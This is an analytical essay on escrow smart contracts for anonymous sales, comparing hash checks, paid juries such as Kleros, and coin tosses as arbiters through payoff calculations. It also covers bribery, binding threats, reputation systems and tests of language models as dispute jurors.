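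But the money game has other equilibria, and the parties can play them whatever happened to the book. If both always report delivery, neither can gain by contradicting the other, and the seller keeps the book and takes the 100. If both always report no delivery, the seller never ships. In a third equilibrium, both report at random, with the seller reporting delivery two thirds of the time and the buyer one third. They disagree five times in nine, and each time the contract destroys 300.

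If the parties report in turn, honest trade is no longer an equilibrium. A seller who reports first can force a false confirmation, as Goharshady showed. If the buyer reports first, the seller does best to repeat her report, so she always reports no delivery and gets her money back. In either case, the seller has no reason to ship.

Schwartzbach's paper on payment schemes defines strong security by what deviators lose and does not separately require honest play to be the only equilibrium. That is sufficient there because the players move in turn and see every earlier move, so a strict incentive at every point leaves only one equilibrium. When players report simultaneously, a contract without evidence can give them strict incentives to be honest, but it cannot make honest play the only equilibrium.

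### A little evidence

Mamageishvili and Schlegel start from a contract that pays the seller only if the buyer reports that a file arrived, and never checks the report. To keep the buyer from lying for money, the contract pays her the same amount whatever she reports, which leaves her indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Honest trade is an equilibrium, but there are also bad equilibria, and the parties will sign only if both expect the honest one.

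The bad equilibria disappear if the contract sometimes requires proof from the seller when the buyer reports that nothing came. The calculation is easy to adapt to the book sale if we assume that a seller can prove delivery only when he shipped. The buyer deposits 105. If she confirms delivery, the seller gets 100 and she gets 5 back. If she complains, the contract requires proof one time in ten. The seller gets the 100 if he provides it, and the buyer gets her 105 back if he can't. If she complains and the contract doesn't require proof, it destroys the money.

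A buyer who has the book loses 5 by complaining, because she gives up the 5 she would get by confirming and can never win. A buyer without it gets 10.5 on average by complaining and 5 by confirming, so she complains. The seller gets 80 by shipping the book and nothing by keeping it. Every honest move is strictly better, even though the contract checks evidence in only a tenth of complaints. If it never checked, a cheated buyer would have no reason to complain.

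A contract needs fewer checks if it can destroy money. Mamageishvili and Schlegel prove that a contract with the smallest possible deposits can then work with any positive chance of a check. If it must pay everything out to the two parties, it has to check every complaint when proof costs the seller no more than sending the file, and at least half of them when proof costs twice as much.

Reports from other buyers can also serve as evidence. *Incentive-Compatible Escrow Mechanisms* (Witkowski, Seuken and Parkes, 2011) studies an online marketplace that holds the payments of two buyers who bought from the same seller. If a buyer reports that her item came as described, the seller gets her payment. If she reports a problem, the seller doesn't get paid, and the other buyer gets a full refund. A buyer's refund never depends on her own report, so she gains nothing by lying or by telling the truth.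 If the seller trusts the buyers to be honest, he has a strict incentive to ship, but the buyers have only a weak incentive to report honestly.

Witkowski and colleagues then make the buyers' incentive strict by relying on differences in how accurately sellers describe their goods. If one buyer had a good experience, the other buyer is more likely to have had one too. For example, suppose half of all sellers satisfy 95% of their buyers and the other half satisfy 65%. After a good experience, the chance that the other buyer was satisfied is about 83%, and after a bad one it is about 69%.

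A simple bonus can use this difference. It pays a buyer 1 if she and the other buyer both report a good experience, and 3 if both report a bad one. If the other buyer is honest, a satisfied buyer expects 0.83 from reporting a good experience and 0.52 from reporting a bad one. A dissatisfied buyer expects 0.69 and 0.94, so each does strictly better by telling the truth. But in this example, two buyers who always report a bad experience each collect 3 every time, and neither gains by switching to the truth alone.

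The paper's method also requires the marketplace to know how sellers' reliability varies, and at least two buyers to deal with the same seller. Schwartzbach objects that buyers and sellers could collude if few people were trading. A stranger who sells one used book under a new pseudonym has only one buyer, so any evidence about the trade has to come from somewhere else.

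## How good is the evidence that real arbiters can use?

A contract can check some evidence by itself. It can do this for a file but not for a book, so the error rate γ for the book depends on whoever judges the dispute.

### Files that a contract can check

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, describe a contract for selling a file whose hash the buyer already knows.

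1. The seller publishes a contract with the price and the file's hash, and puts down a deposit.
2. The buyer pays the price and adds a deposit of her own.
3. The seller encrypts the file and the contract's serial number with his private key, which acts as a signature, and then with the buyer's public key, so that only she can read it. He sends her the result outside the blockchain.
4. The buyer decrypts the file and compares its hash with the published one. She then accepts, or complains and submits the signed message as evidence.
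5. If she accepts, the seller gets the price and both deposits go back. If she complains, the contract hashes the signed file itself. If the hashes differ, she gets all her money back and the seller loses his deposit. If they match, the seller gets the price and she loses hers.

The serial number stops her from submitting a message from another trade. Suppose the price is 100, the file is worth 150 to the buyer, copying it costs the seller nothing, and each deposit is 50. The table lists the buyer's payoff first, then the seller's.

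| Seller sends | Buyer accepts | Buyer complains |
|---|---|---|
| the right file | 50, 100 | 0, 100 |
| a signed wrong file | −100, 100 | 0, −50 |
| a message that nobody can decrypt | −100, 100 | −150, −50 |

In the first two rows the buyer strictly prefers to tell the truth, so the seller does better by sending the right file. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari conclude that honest trade is the only subgame perfect equilibrium whenever both deposits are above zero.

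The case in the bottom row weakens that result. An undecipherable message carries no signature, so the contract cannot determine whether the seller sent it or the buyer made it up, and destroys both deposits and the payment. A buyer who receives garbage therefore loses less by accepting it than by disputing it, but the paper omits this move from its list of the buyer's options. If the buyer accepts garbage, the seller earns 100 by sending it, the same as by sending the file, and he prefers to send garbage if he would rather keep the file. The hash check is close to perfect for messages the seller signed, but it is worthless for unsigned ones. The binding threats that Landis and Schwartzbach studied are a separate weakness.

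A matching hash also proves only that the file is the one the buyer asked for, so she needs a reliable source for the hash. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari suggest extending the scheme to physical goods by locking them in a box and selling the digital key, but somebody must first confirm that the goods are in the box.

### Proof at a price

Mamageishvili and Schlegel allow for evidence that exists but costs money to produce, such as a photo or video that randomly chosen members of the network examine for a fee. In their file sale, more frequent checks allowed smaller deposits. They also work out the best frequency of checks when only the seller sends messages to the contract.

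Let g be the seller's gain from cheating, k the cost of a proof, and d the cost of tying up one unit of money until the trade ends. If the contract checks a share α of all sales, the deposits must total g/α + k. The expected cost of checks and deposits together is lowest at

α = √(dg / ((1 − d)k)),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With a gain of 20, a proof that costs 5 and d = 1%, the contract should check about one sale in five, with deposits of about 105. Checks and deposits then cost about 1 each per sale. If d rises to 4%, it should check two sales in five, with deposits of about 54.

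The model assumes that a seller who sent the item can always prove it and that a cheat never can. This is optimistic for a book, because a postal receipt proves that a parcel was sent but not what was in it. Someone has to look at the photos, and the model assumes that person is careful and honest.

### Reports from other buyers

Witkowski and colleagues designed a marketplace that replaces the examiner with a second buyer. Sellers have a strict incentive to ship, but buyers have only a weak incentive to report honestly unless the escrow knows how much sellers' reliability varies.

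Even then, a seller can trade with an accomplice. He ships nothing, the accomplice reports a good experience, and the escrow passes the accomplice's money to him. The pair lose only the marketplace's fee, and they get a refund whenever the other buyer in the match reports a bad experience. If 20% of buyers are dissatisfied and the price is 100, the refund averages 20. At the time, eBay charged 9% of the price, capped at $100, so its fee would deter the scheme only if fewer than 9% of buyers were dissatisfied. Witkowski and colleagues expected the real share to be below 9%.

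Two buyers can also collude by both reporting bad experiences to trigger each other's refunds. The remedy is to match each buyer with a random buyer from a different seller. With 102 sales in a day, two colluders are then matched only one time in a hundred, so the expected gain from colluding is about 1 on a price of 100.

### Why a paid jury may toss coins

For a single used book, the remaining option is to ask strangers to weigh the evidence. In the simplest version, which Schwartzbach compares to jury duty, a randomly chosen panel sees the evidence and the majority decides.

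If each juror on this panel gets a fixed fee, none of them has a reason to read the file. They are anonymous, don't care who wins, and earn the same either way. Reading takes time, so a juror who cares only about money votes at random. The majority of an odd number of fair coin tosses is itself a fair coin toss, so γ returns to ½ and no wager gives strict incentives. The traders could get the same result without paying three jurors by running a three-message coin toss themselves. A juror who always votes for the buyer saves the same effort and is no more useful.

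### Paying jurors to agree

Kleros, a court that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, ties jurors' pay to their votes. Prospective jurors stake Kleros's own token in a specialised sub-court, and a larger stake gives a better chance of selection, according to Oxford Law Blogs. The jurors read the evidence and vote. Those who voted with the majority share the fees and part of the minority's stakes.

Either party can appeal to a panel of twice as many jurors plus one. According to Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3*, jurors' rewards depend on the final ruling, so a juror who expects a successful appeal should ignore the current majority. Nethermind's *Kleros 2.0* describes a "lone voice of reason" effect, in which a sole dissenter whose vote is upheld on appeal collects all the fees and lost stakes of her round.

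In the freelance dispute from *Accord*, whose design follows Kleros's incentives, the three jurors share 15 in fees and a juror in the minority loses 200. If the majority splits that 200 equally and the stakes are in the same currency as the fees, one juror's payoffs are:

| The other two jurors vote | She votes for the buyer | She votes for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| both for the buyer | 5 | −200 |
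| one each way | 107 | 107 |
| both for the seller | −200 | 5 |

The evidence, which isn't in the table, matters to an arbiter only because it helps her guess how the others will vote. If a tracking record shows that the parcel arrived, she expects the others to read it the same way. The truth becomes a focal point because strangers who can't talk to each other have little else to coordinate on.

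Arbiters could converge just as well on a crude rule of thumb. In a reply to critics, the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros* discusses the risk that jurors converge on the "lowest common denominator", meaning whatever the least sophisticated of them would choose. For example, they might side with the buyer whenever the seller has no tracking number.

The payments depend only on the votes, so jurors play the same game whether or not the book arrived. As with the traders' money game, any equilibrium of the votes is possible in both cases. If everyone always votes for the buyer, a juror who dissents loses 200 even when the book arrived, so the penalties can sustain a bad convention as strongly as a good one.

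### When agreement leads to the truth

In *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2022) argue that suitable payments can still make such a jury right with high probability. In their model, a juror decides how much effort to spend and then whether to vote with or against her reading of the case. With no effort, she is right half the time. Effort makes "well-informed" jurors more accurate and "misinformed" jurors less accurate, and no juror knows which kind she is.

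Any payment rule that depends only on how many jurors voted the same way has two proven weaknesses. First, there is always an equilibrium in which no juror makes any effort, because reading the file doesn't help a juror match others who vote at random. Second, every equilibrium that tends towards the truth has a mirror image in which everyone votes the opposite way, and the jury is wrong as often as it is right in the original.

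Their formulas are easy to apply to three well-informed jurors who each get w for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. In one of their examples, effort that costs 1 raises accuracy from 50% to 82%, and effort that costs 2 raises it to 93%. On this curve, a juror with accuracy a gains accuracy at a rate of 1 − a per unit of effort cost.

Being right pays only if the other two agree with each other, since otherwise her own vote makes the majority. Both are right with probability a² and both wrong with probability (1 − a)², so being right instead of wrong adds w(a² − (1 − a)²) = w(2a − 1) to her average pay. She stops adding effort when

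(1 − a) × w(2a − 1) = 1.

The product (1 − a)(2a − 1) is never larger than 1/8, so nobody makes any effort when w is below 8. At w = 12.5 there are three equilibria, not counting mirror images. The last column gives the escrow margin x(1 − 2γ) for a price and wager of 100, before applying the limit of 80 that the seller's first move sets for the book.

| Each juror's accuracy | Panel's error rate γ | Escrow margin |
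|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.8% | 94.4 |
| 60% | 35.2% | 29.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The escrow theorem takes γ as given, but here the same jurors with the same pay can produce a nearly perfect arbiter, a mediocre one or one no better than a coin toss, depending on which equilibrium they play. The jurors gain little from reaching the accurate equilibrium: after subtracting effort, each averages about 9.8 there and 9.4 when everyone votes at random. The traders have a strict incentive to be honest only if the jurors have a strict incentive to read the evidence, and the jurors have that incentive only while each expects the others to read it too.

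Caragiannis and Schwartzbach simulated panels of 100 jurors to see which equilibrium they reach. The jurors began with some effort and then adjusted to how the others had voted. With an initial effort of 1 and a reward of up to about 2.5 for majority voters, rulings were mostly random. Above that reward the results changed sharply, and panels with a clear majority of well-informed jurors found the truth while those with a misinformed majority reliably ruled wrongly. When the initial effort was small, rulings were mostly random even at a reward of 3.

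The lowest payments that should have led 75% of jurors to vote correctly did not work reliably, because the jurors drifted back to making no effort. A real court would not know the minimum payment it needed, since that depends on how hard its jurors find the work.

The claim that juries beat a coin therefore assumes that jurors are well informed on average, start out conscientious, earn enough, don't talk to each other and have no interest in the result. According to Kleros (2026), its researchers are working on one of these problems by testing rules that put less of a juror's stake at risk when other jurors' evaluations suggest that a case is unclear. They want to discourage "lazy voting" without punishing careful jurors in hard cases.

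### What the record of rulings can tell

In 2020, Schwartzbach noted that nobody had measured Kleros's error rate, so it was a conjecture that its jurors converge on the truth. *Accord* puts the court's total at more than 1,000 disputes since 2019. Kleros counts 508 in its Curation Court alone, 235 of them in 2025, and nearly 120 between the Latin American cryptocurrency exchange Lemon and its customers. These figures measure how much the court is used, and its error rate still appears to be unmeasured.

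There is some evidence that jurors agree. In the *Doges on Trial* pilot, jurors ruled on entries to a list of dog pictures. Kleros counted 16 non-unanimous votes up to dispute number 148, leaving out cases under a type of bribery attack. But jurors could look up earlier votes on the blockchain, so some of the agreement may have been copying. Jurors could also agree because they all follow the same rule of thumb.

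In a law journal article, Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos observe that some jurors treat the work as a way to earn a return on their tokens and that wealthier stakers often dominate the pools. They give no figures for either claim.

To measure γ, a researcher would need disputes in which she knows the truth. She could arrange 100 sales, have half the sellers ship and half not, and send every sale to the court with the evidence the parties would have in a real dispute. If the court ruled wrongly in 20 of them, its true error rate would probably lie between 13% and 29%, low enough to rule out that it does no better than a coin toss. The results would also show how often honest and cheating sellers each win, and strict incentives depend on the difference between those two rates.

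Appeals make juries more accurate only if individual jurors are right more than half the time. *Accord* uses the Condorcet formula, which gives the chance that a majority is right when jurors err independently. The costs below assume a fee of 5 per juror.

| Jurors | Cost | Majority right if each juror is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 78% | 43% |
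| 7 | 35 | 87% | 39% |
| 15 | 75 | 95% | 35% |
| 31 | 155 | 99% | 29% |

If each juror is right exactly 50% of the time, a larger panel costs more but is no more accurate. Jurors who look at the same misleading photo also don't err independently, so real panels gain less from size than the table suggests. The largest panel costs more than a book priced at 100. Nethermind expects most parties to appeal only a few times or not at all.

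### Bribes and captured votes

The attacks that Kleros left out of its count are called "p + epsilon" attacks. In the three-juror example, a dishonest seller promises 206 to any juror who votes for him and ends up in the minority. This raises her payoff from the −200 in the table to 6, which is more than the 5 she would earn by joining the majority for the buyer. Voting for the seller is then at least as good as voting for the buyer, however the others vote. If all three jurors see this, they all vote for him, and he pays no bribes because nobody is in the minority.

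The seller needs enough money to make his promise credible. On a panel of three, at most one juror can vote for him and lose, so he needs 206. On a panel of 31, up to 15 jurors can, so he needs about 3,100 at the same stakes. Appeals to larger panels therefore make the attack harder to finance, though a successful briber still pays nothing. Secret ballots give only limited protection, because a juror can prove to a briber how she voted by giving him the random string she used in her commitment.

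A wealthy participant can also buy the votes. In March 2025, according to *Accord*, one holder of about 25% of the voting power in UMA changed the outcome of a $7 million bet on the prediction market Polymarket. UMA weights votes by tokens and does not draw a jury, so the case is little evidence about Kleros's panels. *Accord* advises applications to use its juries only for disputes worth less than the cost of bribing the jurors or buying a majority of the stakes, whichever is cheaper. A dispute over a 100 book is safer in this respect than one over a $7 million bet.

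### Language models as jurors

A language model reads the file every time, so laziness is less of a problem. Three tests of models on real disputes have compared the models' decisions with past rulings.

*CyberJurors* (2026) covers the disputes closest to the sale of a book, e-commerce cases that 17 voters had decided. Ordinary models leaned heavily towards buyers. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy differed by 66.5 percentage points between cases that buyers had won 9 to 8 and cases that sellers had won 9 to 8. The paper's own system, which simulates a jury and draws on earlier verdicts, was less biased. In the cases where it was most certain, those in which it predicted a vote of 0 to 17, it picked the side the voters had chosen 87.9% of the time, more often than the average human juror did. The models tested are older than those available at the end of 2026.

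*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) had five models with web search re-decide 259 disputed Polymarket markets, using only information from before UMA's decision. The models differed clearly in how often they matched UMA and in how consistent they were from run to run. A model that matches UMA's rulings would also reproduce any ruling that a large token holder had captured.

The third test used Kleros's own cases. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, three members of the Kleros team report giving several models 99 disputes between Lemon and its customers, along with the instructions the human jurors had received. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human result. Claude Opus 4.8, the next version, agreed with Opus 4.7 in 88 of the 99.

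Much of that 89% agreement comes from how often Opus 4.7 ruled for the company. An arbiter that always did so would have agreed with it in 85 cases. Opus 4.8 agreed with only 4 of Opus 4.7's 14 rulings for customers, and it put a stricter burden of proof on whoever made the claim. In one case, a customer disputed a $60 charge on a card unused since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer and Opus 4.8 ruled for Lemon.

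None of the three tests can measure how often a model rules for a seller who shipped and how often for one who didn't. Unequal wagers can correct for a model's bias towards one side if honest sellers win more often than cheats. But the traders would have to know the size of the bias, and it can change with the next version of the model.

It also gives whoever writes the contract a new way to cheat. The Kleros team points out that a company that knows which model version favours it has an incentive to name that version in its terms. They propose that contracts disclose the model and version, that parties can object to the choice, and that panels of different models decide cases, since models are cheap enough to use dozens. A panel averages out biases that differ between models, but not biases they all share.

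## When is a coin toss the better arbiter all the same?

An arbiter that weighs evidence depends on the parties to submit it, and strangers must look through all of it before they rule, including items such as postal receipts and photos of a kitchen. In a coin toss, the parties submit only random values, so nobody learns anything about either of them.

### Anonymity

Schwartzbach's argument that full anonymity requires a coin rests on this difference. A trader on a blockchain with built-in anonymity, such as Monero or Zcash, would lose that anonymity by submitting evidence containing personal information. His warning about criminals also depends on the difference, since nobody could enforce rules about what such traders sell.

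The argument is weaker for a book than for the payment, because the seller needs an address to ship the book and learns it whoever settles the dispute. A coin toss only keeps the address from jurors and off the public record. Payments can also reveal who people are. According to Schwartzbach, many convictions of darknet buyers rest on circumstantial data, such as a recent credit card purchase of cryptocurrency for about the price of the goods.

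His lawful alternative is a blockchain with revocable anonymity. Users register with a passport and then open anonymous accounts. A buyer can prove that she is old enough, or that she has a licence for a hunting rifle, without showing who she is. If the police, the courts and perhaps other organisations agree, they can identify an account's owner. This deals better with illegal goods than with missing books, because the courts need evidence of which trader lied before they can unmask the liar.

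### Money, time and bribes

A contested toss ends when the seller opens his commitment or misses his deadline, so the parties don't have to wait for a panel to read the file or for appeals to run out. Anyone can use the public record afterwards to check that the contract followed its rules in reaching the ruling, but not that the honest party won.

The coin doesn't save the traders money in a dispute, though. With a human arbiter, the loser's wager of 100 pays the fee. With a coin toss, no fee is due, but the contract still can't return the 100. Honest play requires that a contested dispute leave the seller with no more than he would get by forfeiting, and the buyer with no less than she would lose by accepting. On average, he must gain nothing and she must lose 100, so the contract must destroy 100. This holds for every division of the stakes that supports honest play. The contract also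 destroys 100 if the winner gets half of the loser's wager, or if it keeps both wagers.

A good jury can be cheaper. If the arbiter errs one time in ten, a wager of 15 makes honesty strictly better, though only by 3.5, and covers a payment of 5 to each of three jurors. A contested dispute then costs the traders 15 between them instead of 100.

A coin toss resists bribery better than a jury because it has no jurors to bribe. Officials who run a lottery can still be bribed. Samaha cites a court in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, where an official apparently took bribes to corrupt the random assignment of cases to judges. In the escrow toss, the parties run the lottery themselves, which leaves only the block producers to bribe. If a trader expects the other side to buy the jury's votes, a fair toss is the better choice for her because it gives her an even chance where she would otherwise expect to lose.

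### What a false complaint costs

A coin toss also makes it cheap to hurt an honest seller. Suppose the wager equals the price, and a buyer who has the book disputes it out of malice. The seller counters. She would have ended with y − x by accepting, and now she averages y − 2x(1 − γ), so she gives up x(1 − 2γ). He would have received x, and now he averages x(1 − γ) − xγ, so he loses 2γx. For each unit that she gives up, he loses

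2γ / (1 − 2γ).

Schwartzbach does not calculate this ratio. It follows from the corrected payoffs.

| Error rate γ | Buyer gives up | Seller loses | Seller's loss per unit she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | no limit, since the attack is free |

The buyer's and seller's losses always add up to the 100 that the contract takes from the loser, and the error rate γ determines how they share it. When γ is above ¼, the seller loses more than the buyer. Suppose the buyer counts a tenth of the seller's losses as her own gain. At γ = 0.45 she would not complain falsely, because she would lose 10 and value the seller's loss of 90 at only 9. At γ = 0.46 she would, because she would lose 8 and value the seller's loss of 92 at 9.2.

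A competitor who wanted to ruin the seller could buy ten books and dispute every purchase. With a coin, the competitor would pay 1,000 on average, the same as for ten honest purchases, and the seller would average −200 instead of 800. With an arbiter that errs one time in ten, the competitor would have to pay an extra 800 on average to take 200 from the seller. A malicious seller faces the same trade-off. If he keeps the book and counters a true complaint instead of forfeiting, he gives up x(1 − 2γ) on average and costs the buyer 2γx.

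The hash contract is also vulnerable to malice. If a buyer who has received the right file submits an undecipherable message as her evidence, the contract destroys the payment and both deposits. With deposits of 50, she ends with 0 instead of 50, and the seller ends with −50 instead of 100, so he loses three times as much as she does. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari concede that their analysis does not cover people who will take a loss to hurt someone else, and suggest that larger deposits may help. Larger deposits raise the buyer's loss, but the seller still loses more. With equal deposits of D, she loses D and he loses 100 + D.

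### Programs that carry out threats

A party can do more damage if it can bind itself in advance. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach model a smart contract as a move made before the game starts. By deploying one, a party permanently removes some of its own branches from the game tree. If only one party has a contract, that party is a Stackelberg leader, committing to a strategy before the other responds.

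Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate the effect with a game in which one player holds a coin and the other can destroy both players. The threat of destruction is empty, so the first player keeps the coin. Once a program makes the threat binding, she hands the coin over. They call a game Stackelberg resilient if such programs, deployed in any order, leave its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. Testing for this is computationally hard in general, but quick for two parties who see each other's moves. The test works back through the game tree and collects the outcomes that the leader can force. The leader can force an outcome on the other party if he can also force a worse one on her when she refuses.

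The hash contract fails the test because a malicious seller can commit to sending a wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. Suppose the price is 100, the file is worth 150 to her, and each deposit is 40. She obeys because she gains 10 by doing so and 0 by refusing.

A deposit above 50 stops this version. Landis and Schwartzbach add that the seller can instead threaten to send garbage, and that this works at any deposit. That is true if a buyer who receives garbage has to dispute it. If she can accept it and lose just the 100, the threat works only for deposits below 150. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) demonstrates a related attack on a game in which several vendors set prices for one buyer.

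Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the escrow contract is resilient when γ is below ½ and the wager is inside its window. Most of the proof relies on four strict inequalities. The table shows both sides of each inequality for a wager of 100.

| Comparison | γ = 0.1 | γ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer with the book: accepting against a countered dispute | 50 > −30 | 50 = 50 |
| Buyer without it: a countered dispute against accepting | −20 > −100 | −100 = −100 |
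| Seller who shipped: countering against forfeiting | 60 > −20 | −20 = −20 |
| Seller who kept it: forfeiting against countering | 0 > −80 | 0 = 0 |

When the wager equals the price, the gap in every row is x(1 − 2γ), so all four close together at γ = ½.

The second row protects the buyer from a thief who has committed to countering her dispute. At γ = 0.1 she still disputes, but with a coin and a wager of 100 she loses 100 whether she disputes or not.

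With a coin and a wager of 101, the seller's threat to counter works. A countered dispute costs the buyer (100 + 101)/2 = 100.5 on average and conceding costs her 100, so if the seller is bound to counter, she strictly prefers to let him keep her money. In general, she saves (λ − x)/2 by conceding. The program lets him collect 100 without ever having to counter, whereas without it he would forfeit and she would get her refund.

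In the model, the buyer can bind herself too. If she moves first and commits to accept the book if it arrives and dispute if it doesn't, a seller facing the wager of 101 gets 80 by sending the book and 0 by keeping it, so he sends it. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) shows more generally that commitments of this kind can sustain efficient outcomes that are not Nash equilibria of the original game. Outside the model, an honest buyer can't write such a program, because a smart contract can't detect whether the book arrived. A dishonest seller can still write his, because it only has to react to a dispute, which is a message on the blockchain.

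### Reputation

Where the contract leaves a tie, a small loss of future business could break it. Dellarocas (2003), in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, models a marketplace like eBay, where a seller offers one item after another to new buyers who pay in advance. Each buyer rates the purchase as good or bad, and the site publishes the number of bad ratings among the last N. An honest seller can still get a bad result through bad luck, with probability α, and a cheating seller gets one with a higher probability β. Buyers bid less when they see bad ratings.

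Let ρ be the second-highest bidder's value for a good item divided by what it costs the seller to supply it, and let δ be the chance that there will be another sale. If the site shows only the latest rating, a seller with a clean record can have a reason to deliver when

ρ > 1 / (δ(β − α)²).

Suppose two bidders value the book at 150, sending it costs the seller 20, one honest parcel in ten goes wrong, and a cheat's parcel never arrives. Then ρ is 7.5, and the condition holds if the chance of another sale is above about 16%. If the seller valued the book at 80, that chance would have to be above 66%. So reputation works best where the seller's profit is large compared with what he saves by cheating. Dellarocas also proves that publishing a longer history does not increase the most a seller can earn.

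In the coin-toss contract, a seller's record helps deter him from stealing. In the equilibrium where buyers give in, he gets 100 by keeping the book and 80 by sending it, so a bad rating that costs him more than 20 in later sales would make him ship. His record does not stop a buyer from lying about a delivered book. Dellarocas's buyers appear only once and have no records.

Buyers on a public blockchain could have records too, but these are hard to interpret when a coin decides disputes. If an arbiter errs one time in ten, an outsider who had no idea who was lying can be 90% sure after the ruling that the loser lied. After a coin toss, the outsider knows no more than before and can only count each trader's disputes. A cheated buyer who complains then harms her record as much as a liar harms his.

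Ratings also depend on honest raters. Dellarocas assumes that buyers tell the truth, reasoning that a buyer who will not return gains nothing by lying. But she gains nothing by telling the truth either, so the tie now occurs in the rating instead of the dispute. Side payments can make truthful ratings strictly better, but they need other buyers to compare with. If one rating in ten is wrong, the required chances of another sale in the example rise from 16% to 21% and from 66% to 82%.

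A record is also useless if its owner can drop it. In Dellarocas's model, a seller who can return under a new name with a clean record always cheats, and buyers expect it. The remedy is to give newcomers the worst possible record, so that nobody gains by starting again. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, reach a similar result for a large group of players who meet at random and can each gain by cheating the other. Cooperation survives if newcomers accept bad treatment at first. If a few players are malicious, or people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better, so honest newcomers are treated badly because some newcomers might be cheats.

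Friedman and Resnick consider an entry fee, which lets people trust newcomers but keeps out those who have little to gain from joining. They prefer a certificate provider that gives each person a single identifier for each community, doesn't link it to the person's real name, and never replaces it. A market for used books could combine such identifiers with a coin toss, but it would need an issuer that can tell people apart, and everyone could see which sales were made by the same trader. Fully anonymous traders have no record to lose, because nobody can connect one trade to the next. Traders must therefore give up some of their anonymity, which is the best reason to use a coin, before reputation can break the coin's ties.

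### Deciding cases by lot

Lawyers have long argued about whether chance should decide disputes. Samaha describes a Michigan judge, Helen Brown, who had to decide whether two children would spend Christmas Eve with their father or their grandparents. She found the arguments equally compelling and ordered a coin toss, which the father won. The state's highest court censured her, though she also faced an unrelated charge. A New York judge lost the right to hold office after tossing a coin to choose between a 20-day and a 30-day jail sentence.

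Samaha thinks that Brown's choice was rational. He finds lotteries most attractive when competing claims to something indivisible look equally strong, when other methods would tempt people into destructive behaviour, or when randomizing can produce knowledge, as in drug trials. A ban on lotteries has drawbacks too, because judges may pretend to be certain or let their biases break the tie. He still defends the ban as a sensible rule for fallible judges who need the public's confidence. The only real exception he finds is jointly owned land, which courts in some states divide into plots of roughly equal value and distribute by lot.

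A dispute over a book does not fit these conditions well. One party is lying, so their claims are not equally strong, even though the contract has no information that favors either one. The money in dispute is also easy to divide.

If the contract split the stakes instead of tossing for them, each party would get the average result of the toss for certain. With the price and both wagers at 100, it would return 100 to each and destroy the remaining 100. The wagers then have no purpose, so the contract could drop them and destroy the payment whenever the buyer disputes and the seller counters. The buyer loses 100 whether by accepting or by a countered dispute, and the seller gets nothing from either forfeiting or countering. Honest play is an equilibrium with the same three ties as before, and the traders don't need a second deposit, commitments or risk neutrality.

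Schwartzbach does not discuss this version. Compared with it, a toss gives a cheated buyer an even chance of getting all her money back and an even chance of losing 200. She may prefer the toss, but the payoffs in his model give her no reason to.

Samaha's objections to lotteries apply almost unchanged to the escrow contract. A lottery ignores merit, gives the loser no reasons and weakens the incentive to become deserving. It also conflicts with the burden of proof, since a claimant who proves nothing wins half the time. Many people dislike coin tosses even when none of these objections matters. In the experiments in *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010), people agreed that no argument decisively favored either option but still strongly opposed letting a coin decide.

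Secrecy about the method also matters. In the model in *The Judging Game* (Sandroni and Katz, 2025), clear cases settle, and a judge who studies the rest comes to regret the wasted effort. But if judges ignore the merits and litigants find out, clear cases stop settling, and the merits become worth studying again. Traders who sign a coin-toss contract know from the start that the arbiter ignores the merits, so they have no reason to settle clear cases.

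Traders do agree to the coin in advance, which Brown's litigants did not. *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications* (Abramowicz, 2025) also relies on consent, proposing that victims of mass torts privately agree to pool their claims and have courts decide a random sample. Brennan-Marquez, Brown and Henderson (2024) propose a lottery that would send some criminal cases to trial, partly to audit the police and prosecutors. In both proposals, chance selects the cases to be heard, but their outcomes depend on the evidence.

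The escrow contract could use a coin in the same way. Suppose it sends a share a of contested disputes to a jury with error rate γ_j and settles the others by a fair toss. The combined error rate is aγ_j + (1 − a)/2, and the margin for honesty is

a × x(1 − 2γ_j).

If a jury that errs one time in ten hears a quarter of the disputes and a coin toss decides the rest, the combined error rate is 0.4 and the margin is 20. Three jurors at 5 each cost an average of 3.75 per dispute. The parties must not know beforehand which disputes the jury will hear, and the contract must choose them at random in a way neither party can influence. Traders who want full anonymity can't use this arrangement, since they would have to submit evidence or lose in one dispute in four.

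### Hash check, jury and coin

The table compares the three arbiters for a price of 100, with deposits of 50 in the hash contract and wagers of 100 in the other two.

| | Hash check | Jury | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades it can cover | files whose hash the buyer knows | anything the parties can document | any trade |
| Error rate | almost zero for signed messages, but no ruling on unsigned ones | unmeasured, and it may change with pay and jurors' habits | exactly ½ |
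| Incentives for honesty | strict, except when the seller sends garbage | strict if γ is below ½ | ties at three of five moves |
| Cost to a buyer of a malicious complaint | 50, and the seller loses up to 150 | 80 at γ = 0.1, and the seller loses 20 | 0, and the seller loses 100 |
| Binding threats by the seller | can make the buyer forfeit her deposit | no effect if γ is below ½ and the wager is in its window | can make theft succeed if the wager is above the price |
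| Money the parties must put up | two deposits in every trade | two wagers, only in a contested dispute | two wagers, only in a contested dispute |
| What outsiders learn from a dispute | the file | whatever evidence the parties submit | two random bits and a random string |
| Whom an attacker could bribe | block producers | jurors, large token holders and block producers | block producers |
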